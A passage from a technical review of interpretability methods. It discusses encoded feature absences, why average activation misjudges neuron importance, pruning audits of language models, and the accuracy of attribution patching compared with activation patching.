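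Next, they trained a small network to tell images that contained a green pixel from images that didn't. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The network had no constants, so the "no green" output needed positive input from somewhere else. It learned a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue and a negative weight from a channel that responded to green. (A channel is what earlier sections called a feature map.)

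On an image without green, IG attributed the "no green" output to the red and blue pixels, which were useless for telling the classes apart. On an image with green, it gave the green pixel a negative score. The "green" output also had a negative weight from the red and blue channel. Training sometimes failed, and Hesse and colleagues report the best of five runs, so the experiment shows that a network can learn to encode a feature's absence, but not how readily it does.

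They also tried a counterfactual explanation, which finds the part of one image that would change the prediction if swapped with part of another. It picked out the green pixel but could not distinguish a network that relied on the pixel's presence from one that relied on its absence.

IG used the same formula on both images and missed the green pixel only on the image that lacked it. Attribution can therefore find encoded absences, but it misses them in its standard use, when it is applied to the input whose prediction needs explaining.

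### Patches in ImageNet photographs

In larger networks, nobody knows in advance which absences matter. Hesse and colleagues took each channel in the last layer before the classifier and found the 100 ImageNet images that activated it most. They also searched the dataset for the patches of 48 by 48 pixels that activated the channel least and most. They pasted one of these patches, or a random patch as a control, into a random corner of each image and measured the channel's activation again. The table gives the mean activation over all channels.

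| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

For the convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet-50, each figure is a channel's activation averaged over all positions in the image. In VGG19, the least activating patches lowered the mean by 2.04 and random patches lowered it by 0.30, so damage to the image can't explain most of the drop. ViT-B/16, a transformer, processes an image as a set of small pieces. Its figures use the piece with the lowest activation and aren't comparable with the others, but the least activating patches again gave the lowest mean.

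The effect was statistically significant in 512 of 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. These shares are less striking than they sound, because a channel would not show the effect only if even its least activating patches lowered its average no more than random patches did. The averages can also go below zero, so a patch with very negative totals can lower a channel's average without suppressing anything elsewhere in the image. In VGG19, the next ReLU would replace those negative totals with 0.

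A test of ResNet-50's predictions is more useful for judging whether the suppression matters. For each correctly classified image, Hesse and colleagues chose the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches near the border. This changed the prediction in 84% of cases, against 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another animal can also add evidence for that animal. When they prevented every neuron's activation from rising above its original value, the rates fell to 8.2% for the least activating patches and 3.5% for random ones. Suppression alone therefore changes some predictions, but most of the changes in the 84% depended on activations rising. The 8.2% figure may be too low because the test used patches for only one channel per image.

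The patches can also be used to test an older way of describing neurons. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, match the regions where a neuron is active with labelled regions of images to produce descriptions such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Adding "NOT blue" improves the match if the neuron is rarely active on blue regions, whether or not blue suppresses it. For the VGG19 channels whose descriptions contain a NOT, patches of the excluded concept gave a mean of 2.51, against 2.53 for random patches, so a NOT in a description is poor evidence of inhibition.

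In three examples from ResNet-50, the image patches that least activated a channel responding to one class came from similar classes. For instance, a channel important for border collies encoded the absence of features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This would make sense as a way to tell similar breeds apart, but Hesse and colleagues hand-picked three of eight patches for each example to make it clear.

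### Removing a bias and leaving its other half

Encoded absences matter in practice when someone uses attribution scores to correct a model. In a public collection of skin photographs, many benign lesions appear next to a coloured patch, and a network can learn to use the patch instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and no malignant one.

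An established correction penalises, during training, any IG attribution for the "benign" score that falls on the coloured patch. Hesse and colleagues compared this with a penalty that also covers attributions for the "malignant" score on the same images. The figures are accuracies averaged over the two classes and five training runs.

| Training | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
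|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Penalty on the benign score | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Penalty on both scores | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

With the usual penalty, the network relied much less on the patch as a sign that a lesion was benign, but it still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. It recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and 17% of those with one. A heatmap for the "benign" score would have made the correction look more complete than it was.

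Penalising both scores raised the 17% to 43%. Hesse and colleagues call the resulting model largely debiased, partly because its accuracy on images without patches, 0.81, equals that of a model trained on unbiased images. But a coloured patch still roughly halves the chance that this network recognises a malignant lesion. With a vision transformer, the second penalty helped less, raising accuracy under the reversed bias from 0.56 to 0.60.

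### Cost and limits

Scoring both classes roughly doubled the computation in the skin study. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so scoring every class on every image would take 1,000 times as many heatmaps as scoring only each image's own class. It takes less computation to find the least activating patches first and run non-target attribution only on the images they came from. In ResNet-50, the average negative attribution was 178 on ten such images per channel and 112 on random images.

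The high figure for random images suggests that negative scores alone are weak evidence of inhibition. Gradients are noisy, and reading a negative score as inhibition assumes that whatever replaced the feature would be neutral. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) also proves that a feature that weakly supports a class can get a negative score if the method explains the probability instead of the logit. For example, if a feature raises one class's logit from 1 to 1.1 and its only rival's from 1 to 2, the first class's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.29.

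The direct test is to add the concept and measure the output. Hesse and colleagues tested the skin network this way by adding coloured patches to malignant images, which lowered the average "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73. The negative attribution rose from 927 to 1,469, so well over half of the final amount was present before they added the patches.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) note that standard interpretability tools don't suit inhibition well because ReLU treats excitation and inhibition differently. The setter neuron's total before ReLU is lowest for a spaniel snout without a red coat, but its output there is 0, the same as for a blank image. The snout lowers the output only when there is also a red coat to raise it. Hamblin and colleagues therefore study images that both excite and inhibit a feature, and separate the parts of each image that excite it from the parts that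 inhibit it.

Both remedies also assume that a concept corresponds to a single neuron. A network may instead represent it as a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons' activations. The definition still works if the activation along the direction replaces the activation of the neuron, but finding the direction remains an open research problem. For two of the ResNet-50 channels in the examples, the full sets of eight least activating patches show several different concepts, so "the absence of a Leonberger" would oversimplify what such a channel encodes.

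## Neurons that matter although their average activation is low

A large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so anyone who wants to study or remove some of them needs a way to choose. Average activation is convenient because one run per example records every neuron, whereas ablation usually takes a separate run for every neuron on every example. GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019, would need 184,320 runs per example to cover the neurons in its feed-forward layers. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) reduce the number of runs by performing each ablation on a single vector that summarises many examples of a concept, but they still need a run for every neuron. They also note persistent concerns about the faithfulness of scores based on attention weights or activations, which take less computation.

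Average activation measures how strongly a neuron responds, but not how that response affects the rest of the network.

### Activation, frequency, weight and effect

A neuron's average activation and its causal effect can differ widely, partly because of its activation frequency and its outgoing weights. Activation frequency is the share of inputs on which the neuron's activation is above zero. An outgoing weight is the number by which a later neuron, or the output, multiplies that activation.

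For a ReLU neuron, the average activation equals the frequency times the average activation when the neuron fires. If the neuron feeds straight into the output, it contributes its activation times its outgoing weight, and zero ablation removes exactly that amount. Three invented neurons show how far the rankings can differ:

| Neuron | Fires on | Activation when it fires | Average activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution when it fires |
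|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1% of inputs | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Quiet | all inputs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |
| Loud | all inputs | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The loud neuron's average activation is 50 times that of each of the other two, but it contributes the least when it fires. The quiet neuron matters more than the loud one on the 99% of inputs where the rare neuron doesn't fire, and the rare neuron matters most on the other 1%.

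Averaging the contributions instead of the activations correctly ranks the quiet neuron, at 2, above the loud one, at 0.5. But it puts the rare neuron last, at 0.1. This may be a mistake, depending on which inputs make up the 1% that activate the rare neuron. If they are scans of a rare disease, a doctor would not accept losing the neuron, even if the network still did well on average.

ReLU also makes activations hard to compare because a neuron can be rescaled without changing the network's output on any input. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and constant by 50 multiplies its activation by 50, and dividing its outgoing weights by 50 cancels the change. For the quiet neuron, this raises the activation from 0.1 to 5 and lowers the outgoing weight from 20 to 0.4. The neuron still contributes 2, but it now ties with the loud one for average activation. A factor larger than 50 would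 put it ahead, so two networks can compute the same function with the same neurons and still have opposite rankings by average activation.

Activation frequency doesn't change under this rescaling, but a ranking by frequency would put the rare neuron last and could not distinguish the quiet neuron from the loud one.

Some networks use activation functions that allow negative values, so a neuron's positive and negative activations can cancel out in the average. For example, a neuron that outputs 5 on half the inputs and −5 on the other half has an average activation of 0. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 5, which avoids the cancellation but doesn't fix the other problems.

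### Strong activations and the rest of the range

People often describe a neuron by looking at the few inputs that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect those inputs account for. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn while the network classified the ImageNet validation photographs. For every photograph, they recorded the change in accuracy and in loss (which is higher when the network gives the correct label less probability) and combined the two into one number. They then sorted the photographs by the channel's average activation and added up the absolute effects, starting with the photograph that had the highest average.

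| Most activating photographs | Share of effect, all channels | First layer | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.52% | 0.32% | 2.01% |
| Top 2% | 10.22% | 2.74% | 13.59% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% | 12.42% | 39.38% |
| Top half | 77.46% | 55.23% | 84.55% |

Strong activations matter more than weak ones. The 0.2% of photographs that activate a channel most strongly account for over seven times their share of its effect. But a method that describes a channel from its 15 most activating photographs, the top 0.03%, uses photographs that account for about 0.25% of the channel's effect.

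A channel's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. One channel in the last block responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to animals that look like dogs. A person who saw only the photographs that activated it most would call it a snow detector and have no reason to expect it to affect the classification of a husky on a lawn.

Oikarinen and Weng measured effects by zero ablation, so a photograph on which the channel outputs zero everywhere adds nothing to the total. Their figures therefore leave out anything a channel contributes by outputting zero.

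### A neuron that informs by staying silent

The no-smoke network from the section on different mechanisms computes n = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and outputs 1 − n. Suppose someone tests it on 100 inputs. Both detectors find smoke on 98 of them, (1, 1), and neither does on the other 2, (0, 0). The neuron n outputs 0 on the 98 inputs with smoke and 1 on the 2 without, so its average activation is 0.02.

A researcher could examine the neuron at (1, 1), where the alarm sounds, in several ways:

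| Measurement at (1, 1) | Result |
|---|---|
| Activation | 0 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to n | −1 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 |
| Change in output when n is set to 0 | 0 |
| Change in output when n is set to 1, its value at (0, 0) | −1 |

The neuron's activation is 0, so multiplying it by anything gives 0, and replacing it with 0 changes nothing. The neuron is therefore irrelevant to the alarm by these measures. But it is the only route from the detectors to the output, and the alarm sounds because its activation is 0. Patching in its value from (0, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0.

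The gradient with respect to n does reveal the connection. Multiplying by the activation hides it again.

Zero ablation over the whole dataset does slightly better than zero ablation at (1, 1). With n fixed at 0, the alarm always sounds, which is correct for 98 inputs and wrong for 2. Accuracy falls from 100% to 98%, a loss many people would accept when shrinking a network, even though the network now gets every (0, 0) case wrong.

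Even this small warning appears only if the sample includes (0, 0). If (0, 0) makes up 2% of cases in the long run, a random sample of 100 has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of containing none. On such a sample, the neuron's average activation, activation frequency and zero-ablation effect are all exactly 0.

Shapley values don't help if the baseline is zero, because they give 0 to any neuron that outputs 0 on the input. The players are the neurons of one layer, and an absent neuron outputs 0, so such a neuron has the same activation whether it is present or absent. Adding it to any coalition therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. This holds however strongly the later layers would react if the neuron fired. With a baseline of zero, IG also gives the neuron 0, just as it gives 0 to a black pixel when the baseline is black.

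The neuron is easy to find with attribution scores that use (0, 0) as the baseline. IG then gives it a score of 1, as in the earlier comparison of the two alarm networks. The score is only 0.02 when the baseline is the dataset's average activation.

Patching in arbitrary values can make almost any neuron look important, because most neurons in a classifier are silent on a given photograph and forcing one to fire will often change some score. This objection is weaker when the value comes from an input chosen to answer a particular question. For the question "Why did the alarm sound, when it would have stayed quiet without smoke?", the comparison input is (0, 0), where the neuron's activation is 1. A neuron that is silent on both inputs is not part of the answer. Without such a comparison, asking which silent neurons mattered has no useful answer.

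### Zeroing the quietest rows of a language model

An example with invented neurons can't show how poorly average activation measures importance in practice. *Faithfulness to Refusal*, a preprint by Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) from the company Lexsi Labs, tested this measure in five open language models by removing the parts that different criteria ranked as least important.

A "neuron" here is one row of a weight matrix, which holds all the weights that produce one output number. Some rows belong to feed-forward layers and others to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. Setting a row and the constant added to its result to zero makes its output zero for every input. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows.

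Eswar and colleagues ranked all the rows of each model together by seven criteria:

- random order
- the average size of the row's weights
- the row's weights multiplied by the typical size of its inputs, adapted from a pruning method called Wanda
- the absolute value of the row's output, averaged over 128 passages from Wikipedia
- LRP
- IG
- the average of the LRP and IG ranks

They then zeroed the lowest 30% and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text. Perplexity is lower when a model gives more probability to the tokens (words or parts of words) that actually come next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10.

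| Model | Unmodified | Random | Average activation | LRP | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 548,318 | 93,828 | 288 | 603 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 101,662 | 89,751 | 599 | 993 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 762,286 | 139,874 | 830 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 7.19 million | 65,913 | 724 | 229 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 3.16 billion | 188 million | 514 | 135 |

LLaMA-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that assigned every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing the 30% of rows with the lowest average activation raised LLaMA's perplexity above that level, so those rows clearly mattered as a group. Still, removing rows in order of average activation worked better than removing them in random order in all five models, so average activation does carry some information about importance.

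The result favours IG and LRP, which take account of what later layers do with a row's output, over average activation, which doesn't. The advantage was smaller on eight standard tests of language ability, on which LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 67.1% before any changes. With 30% of rows zeroed, it averaged 38.3% when the rows were ranked by IG, 29.9% by average activation, 29.2% by LRP and 31.6% in random order. Although a perplexity of 830 is far lower than 139,874, both models did about equally badly on these tests. With 10% of rows zeroed, IG kept most of the accuracy, at 58.4%, while LRP and average activation fell to 32.5% and 27.7%.

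Gemma-3-12B was the one exception: at low rates, average activation was the better way to choose which rows to remove. Zeroing the 5% or 10% of rows with the lowest average activation left perplexity at 19.0, while zeroing 10% chosen by IG raised it to 57.1 and 10% chosen by LRP raised it to 36.3. This advantage disappeared at 15%, where zeroing rows by average activation raised perplexity to 680.

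#### A stable ranking can be wrong

A ranking can misjudge which neurons matter even if it barely changes when computed on different data, which researchers sometimes take as a reason to trust it. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings from 8 passages with rankings from all 128. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the rank correlation was 0.994 for average activation, 0.965 for IG and 0.913 for LRP. The adapted Wanda criterion had the highest correlation of the four, 0.9998, but zeroing neurons according to its ranking gave a perplexity of 360,083.

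A ranking can be stable without identifying the important rows. Ranking them by their position in the file, for example, would be perfectly stable, but nobody would expect it to find the important ones. Stability suggests that 8 passages are enough to estimate average activation, but it isn't evidence that average activation measures importance.

#### False negatives

In an appendix, Eswar and colleagues separately analyze false negatives on LLaMA-3.2-1B. They count a neuron as dangerous if modifying it raises perplexity above 33, twice the unmodified model's value. They report that average activation missed 35.2% of the dangerous neurons, the Wanda criterion 41.4%, LRP 1.0% and IG none.

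The definition of the 35.2% figure is unclear, but it seems to be the share of rows marked for removal that turned out to be dangerous, rather than the share of dangerous rows that the ranking missed. 30% of the model's 376,832 rows is about 113,000, and the 39,782 rows behind the figure are 35.2% of that. The analysis also works with groups of rows. Four of the 32 groups for average activation were dangerous, and a group of thousands can be dangerous even if most of its rows are not. Under either definition, average activation marked far more damaging rows as safe than IG did, but 35.2% is not an estimate of how often a single neuron with low average activation matters.

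#### Which layers a ranking picks

Much of the gap could arise simply because the rankings pool rows from every layer, and typical activations can differ between layers for reasons unrelated to importance. By the same rescaling argument, one could, for example, multiply some rows in LLaMA's feed-forward layers by 10 and divide the weights applied to their outputs by 10 without changing the model's predictions.

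LRP and IG placed most of the importance in the early and middle layers, so they mostly spared those layers. Eswar and colleagues ran a control that zeroed as many rows in each layer as LRP or IG did, but chose them at random. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, zeroing random rows in LRP's per-layer numbers gave a perplexity of 459, lower than the 830 from LRP's own choice of rows. Using IG's per-layer numbers, random rows gave 1,301, compared with 97.8 for the rows IG chose.

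Picking the right layers therefore explains most of the drop in perplexity from 762,286, and all of LRP's advantage over random order. IG also picked better rows within the layers. A fairer test of average activation would zero the rows with the lowest average activation in each layer, as many per layer as IG zeroed. If perplexity were then well below 1,301, such rows would be safer to remove than the main result suggests.

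The same caution applies to the rank correlation of −0.44 between average activation and IG on this model. Rows with low average activations tended to get high IG scores, but part of that could come from layers that have low activations and high IG scores overall, even if the rows within each layer show no such pattern.

The audit also gets all its results by zeroing rows. If a row's output is already zero on nearly all inputs, zeroing it changes the output on very few of them, so the audit mostly detects rare and quiet rows of the first two kinds. Zeroing a counterpart of the no-smoke neuron could barely change the perplexity that the audit measures.

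### Neurons at the top of the ranking

Other comparisons test the opposite end, by removing the neurons that a criterion ranks highest. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, did this in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two models that take both images and text. They masked the top 1% of feed-forward neurons and measured how much performance dropped, relative to the original. On questions about images, the results were:

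| Ranking | Drop, LLaVA | Drop, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.85% | 2.45% |
| Activation frequency | 11.33% | 5.00% |
| Average activation | 6.82% | 22.05% |
| Wang and colleagues' causal score | 27.30% | 36.50% |

The most active neurons mattered much more than random ones, but those selected by the causal score mattered even more in both models. Neither average activation nor frequency was consistently better than the other. Across all four tasks, selecting neurons by average activation produced mean drops of 8.89% and 12.02% in the two models, compared with 18.38% and 21.91% for the causal score. These means should be treated with some caution because the reported drops for reading text in images are identical in both models for each of the three activation-based rankings, which looks like a copying error.

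To compute a neuron's causal score, Wang and colleagues first measure its support for the correct answer by multiplying its activation by its outgoing weights and projecting the result onto that answer. They then disturb the attention heads that matter most for the task. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that control which earlier tokens it takes information from.) The score is how much the neuron's support falls.

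The second step was important. Without it, the method lowered performance on image questions by 10.20% in LLaVA, more than average activation did, but by only 11.00% in Qwen, half as much as average activation did. Multiplying by outgoing weights ranked the quiet and loud neurons correctly in the invented example, but it was not reliably better than average activation in real models.

The second step can, in principle, also credit a silent neuron. If a head keeps the no-smoke neuron at 0, disturbing the head might let the neuron output 1. The neuron's contribution to the alarm would then fall from 0 to −1, and the score would be 1. Wang and colleagues didn't test for this, and masking the top 1% of a ranking can show that the chosen neurons matter but not how many important neurons the ranking left out.

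A neuron's causal effect can also be compared with how much its activation reveals about the input. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a short record containing a web domain and its IP address, and asked for one of the two. Here a "neuron" is a single number in the output of an attention head. The researchers ranked neurons by how much setting each one to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and separately by how well each one's value distinguished these prompts from unrelated ones, such as arithmetic questions.

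The same neuron came first in both rankings in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons were different but belonged to the same head. In one model, a detector that used only the neuron with the largest causal effect scored 0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a detector that used the full heads scored 1.

A ranking by information would place the silent neuron high, since whether it fires shows which of the two smoke cases occurred. But it would place a neuron just as high if nothing later in the network used its output. Ablation can instead underrate neurons when several carry the same information. As with the two smoke detectors, removing one leaves that information available from the others, so each appears to have no effect. Kadir and colleagues offer this kind of redundancy as an explanation for the disagreements.

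### Large weights

Pruning methods often remove small weights on the assumption that they matter least. In the audit of language models, ranking rows by the average size of their incoming weights, which produce the row's output, did worse than random order on LLaMA-3.1-8B. Perplexity was about 1.05 million after zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows. The size of incoming weights can mislead because, by the rescaling argument, a neuron with small incoming weights may have large outgoing ones.

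In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied single weights, which they call neurons, in three image classifiers. They zeroed weights one at a time, ranked them by the effect on accuracy, and compared this with a ranking by size. At most about 25% of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% that mattered most for accuracy. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%, so size helps predict importance, but most of the weights that mattered most were not among the largest.

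The comparison is unreliable for the larger networks. Zeroing one weight among millions changes accuracy so little that the ranking by effect is mostly noise, which would lower the overlap even if size predicted effect well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the result most reliable for LeNet-5, the smallest of the three networks.

Disturbing many weights at once gives a clearer signal. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of weights lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points. The same change lowered accuracy by 6 points when made to a random 10% and by 1 point when made to the smallest 10%. Accuracy was much more sensitive to changes in the large weights as a group than in the small ones.

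Chen and colleagues also removed groups of weights and retrained what was left. The two ResNets stayed at about chance level on CIFAR-10 after losing the largest 10% of weights, but recovered after losing any other tenth. When they divided the largest 10% into narrower bands, the lasting damage came from removing a band around the top 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the others.

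Disturbing small weights also lowered accuracy noticeably, but only for certain datasets and operations, and the effects were often close to those for random weights. Chen and colleagues report no estimates of variance and don't treat this as an established effect. Their experiments give good reason to protect a few very large weights, but little evidence either way about neurons whose activation is low because their incoming weights are small.

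## Estimated and measured effects of a neuron

Measuring the causal effect of every neuron in a large network takes too long because each measurement needs its own run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single 1,024-token prompt, since each neuron has a separate activation at every token. Attribution scores can be used to estimate these effects instead, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the neurons.

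### Estimating ablation and patching

Let f(h) be the network's output when one neuron's activation is h and the input stays the same. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the output by f(h) − f(0). Activation times gradient estimates this fall, just as gradient times input estimates the effect of setting an input to zero:

f(h) − f(0) ≈ h × ∂f/∂h

This is a first-order Taylor estimate of zero ablation. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) use it in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* to look for neurons that support knowledge of different cultures, where f is the probability of the correct answer.

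The estimate fails when f curves between h and zero. Suppose later layers turn a neuron's output h into f(h) = 4h − h², and h = 3. Then f(3) = 12 − 9 = 3 and f(0) = 0, so ablating the neuron lowers f by 3. The gradient at h = 3 is 4 − 6 = −2, so activation times gradient is −6. The estimate is twice the size of the real effect and has the wrong sign.

Conductance extends IG to hidden neurons by averaging the gradient along a path. For a neuron that moves in a straight line from a reference activation h₀ to its actual activation h, the score is:

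score = (h − h₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂h (h₀ + α(h − h₀)) dα

In the example, the slope falls steadily from 4 at zero to −2 at h = 3. Its average is 1, so the score is 3 × 1 = 3, which is exactly right. Completeness guarantees this when only one activation changes, but a single ablation would have given the same number with less computation. A path saves computation only when many neurons change along it together, as in the original form of conductance, where changing the inputs changes all the neurons. Each neuron's score then also depends on how the others change.

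Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, thought the path version would take too much computation to score every neuron in models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, so they used activation times gradient.

Attribution patching estimates activation patching. If the neuron outputs h on the original input and h′ on a comparison input, the estimated change in output is:

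f(h′) − f(h) ≈ (h′ − h) × ∂f/∂h

The gradient is the one at h. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide the estimates for every neuron at once.

Attribution patching can also give a nonzero score to a neuron whose activation is 0, which activation times gradient never does. For the no-smoke neuron, whose activation rises from 0 to 1 when the smoke is gone, the estimate is (1 − 0) × (−1) = −1, which matches the measured effect.

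However, this works only after the ReLU. The neuron's total before the ReLU is −1 with smoke and 1 without. The ReLU is flat at −1, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0, even though patching the total would silence the alarm just as patching the activation does. Kramár and colleagues therefore measure neurons' activations after the activation function.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

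Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the model has to name the country a city is in. The original prompt names Barcelona, and the comparison prompt names Beijing. Attribution patching found the components with the largest effects using less compute than the other shortcuts the researchers tried, but it ranked a few important components far too low. The researchers describe two common causes of these false negatives.

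One is saturated attention, which is related to the saturation that makes gradient saliency miss inputs. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, and one token's score is 10 higher than the other's. Its weight is 0.99995, and the slope of the softmax there is 0.000045. If patching a key reduces the difference in scores from 10 to 0, the weight falls by 0.5. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.00045, about 1,100 times too small.

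They fix this by recalculating the attention weights with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect, which comes from changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, as −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true total.

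To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop. They block the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculate every score and average the absolute values. When they block the layer that carries the indirect effect in this example, the estimate rises to 1, which raises the average. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer.

On the Barcelona prompt, recalculating the weights produced most of the improvement for attention components. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three largest false negatives among the neurons. Two of these had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so this cancellation could not have occurred there. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many pairs of prompts, because cancellation tends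 to depend on the particular pair.

### How far off the estimates are

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimated and measured effects of connections between components in a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27).

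The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpret as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But the fit's R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and any two sets of numbers with that correlation and equal spread would give a slope of 0.52. The slope is therefore weak evidence of a general overestimate. They have better evidence of overestimation for a few outlying connections, where the effect levelled off as they gradually moved the activation towards its patched value.

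Even so, on two of three tasks, ranking connections by these estimates recovered known circuits better than ACDC, which measures effects directly. The sizes of the scores can be very inaccurate and the ranking still useful, as long as the important connections come out near the top.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the errors. A more accurate estimate adds a second-order term, which depends on how fast the slope changes. If patching moves the activation by δ, the estimate becomes:

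f(h + δ) − f(h) ≈ δ × f′(h) + ½ × δ² × f″(h)

In the example with f(h) = 4h − h², ablation moves the activation from 3 to 0, so δ = −3. The first term is −3 × −2 = 6 and the second is ½ × 9 × −2 = −9. They add up to −3, the true change. An attention head outputs many numbers instead of one, so f″ becomes a matrix called the Hessian. Zhang and Wang use a second backward pass to get the product of the Hessian and δ without computing the whole matrix.

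They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. If a neuron's own activation function were responsible, its curvature should predict the error. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Correcting for the activation function alone left an error of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

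Zhang and Wang conclude that earlier repairs, including those of Kramár and colleagues, are structurally incomplete, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The repair that recalculates attention weights removes an error that arises immediately after a query or key. Zhang and Wang instead patched the outputs of whole heads, and they left the repaired method out of their main comparison.

The table shows some of their results for attention heads. "Names" means working out which of two people received something, "numbers" means choosing a number greater than one in the prompt, and "facts" means recalling a fact. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest measured effects and given as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

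| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2, numbers | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The five-step version divides the change in activation into five smaller steps and applies the correction to each. Using smaller steps mattered most for Pythia-410M, where the patch moved the activations so far that the curvature at the starting point was misleading.

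Zhang and Wang report that the one-step correction cuts the error for attention heads by 72% to 90%. In their full table of 14 combinations of model and task, it cut the error by 92% in one case and by between 4% and 62% in 12 others, and it more than doubled the error in the remaining case. On factual recall, five steps still left errors of 32% to 64%. For neurons scored after their activation function, the correction reduced the error by only 2% to 7%.

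Errors in attribution patching can still change which components a researcher examines. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest measured effect on the names task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

The ratio of the second term to the first can also help identify unreliable first-order estimates, such as the one in the worked example, where the ratio is 9/6 = 1.5. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

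Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the flagged components. But by their count, the one-step correction takes two backward passes per head and prompt. Activation patching takes one forward pass per head, so measuring a flagged head directly should take less computation than correcting its estimate.

The warning can also fail where the function is flat. For the no-smoke neuron's total before the ReLU, the slope and the curvature are both 0, so the corrected estimate is still 0.

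### What a replacement value measures

All of these comparisons treat a measured effect as the truth, although it depends on the replacement value.

Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input. Replacing its activation with the average, or with its value from another input, changes nothing, because the neuron carries no information about the input. Setting it to zero, however, may badly damage the model if later layers depend on the constant 5. Now suppose a neuron outputs 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half. Its average is 5, a value it never takes, so replacing its activation with the average may make later layers behave in a way they never do on real inputs.

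Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values for neurons in four transformers. They use "neuron" to mean a single number in the output of an attention head. They replaced a random half of these neurons and measured accuracy at predicting words or classifying images. They tried the value that each neuron takes most often, as well as zero, the average and values from random inputs. The table shows results for three of the models.

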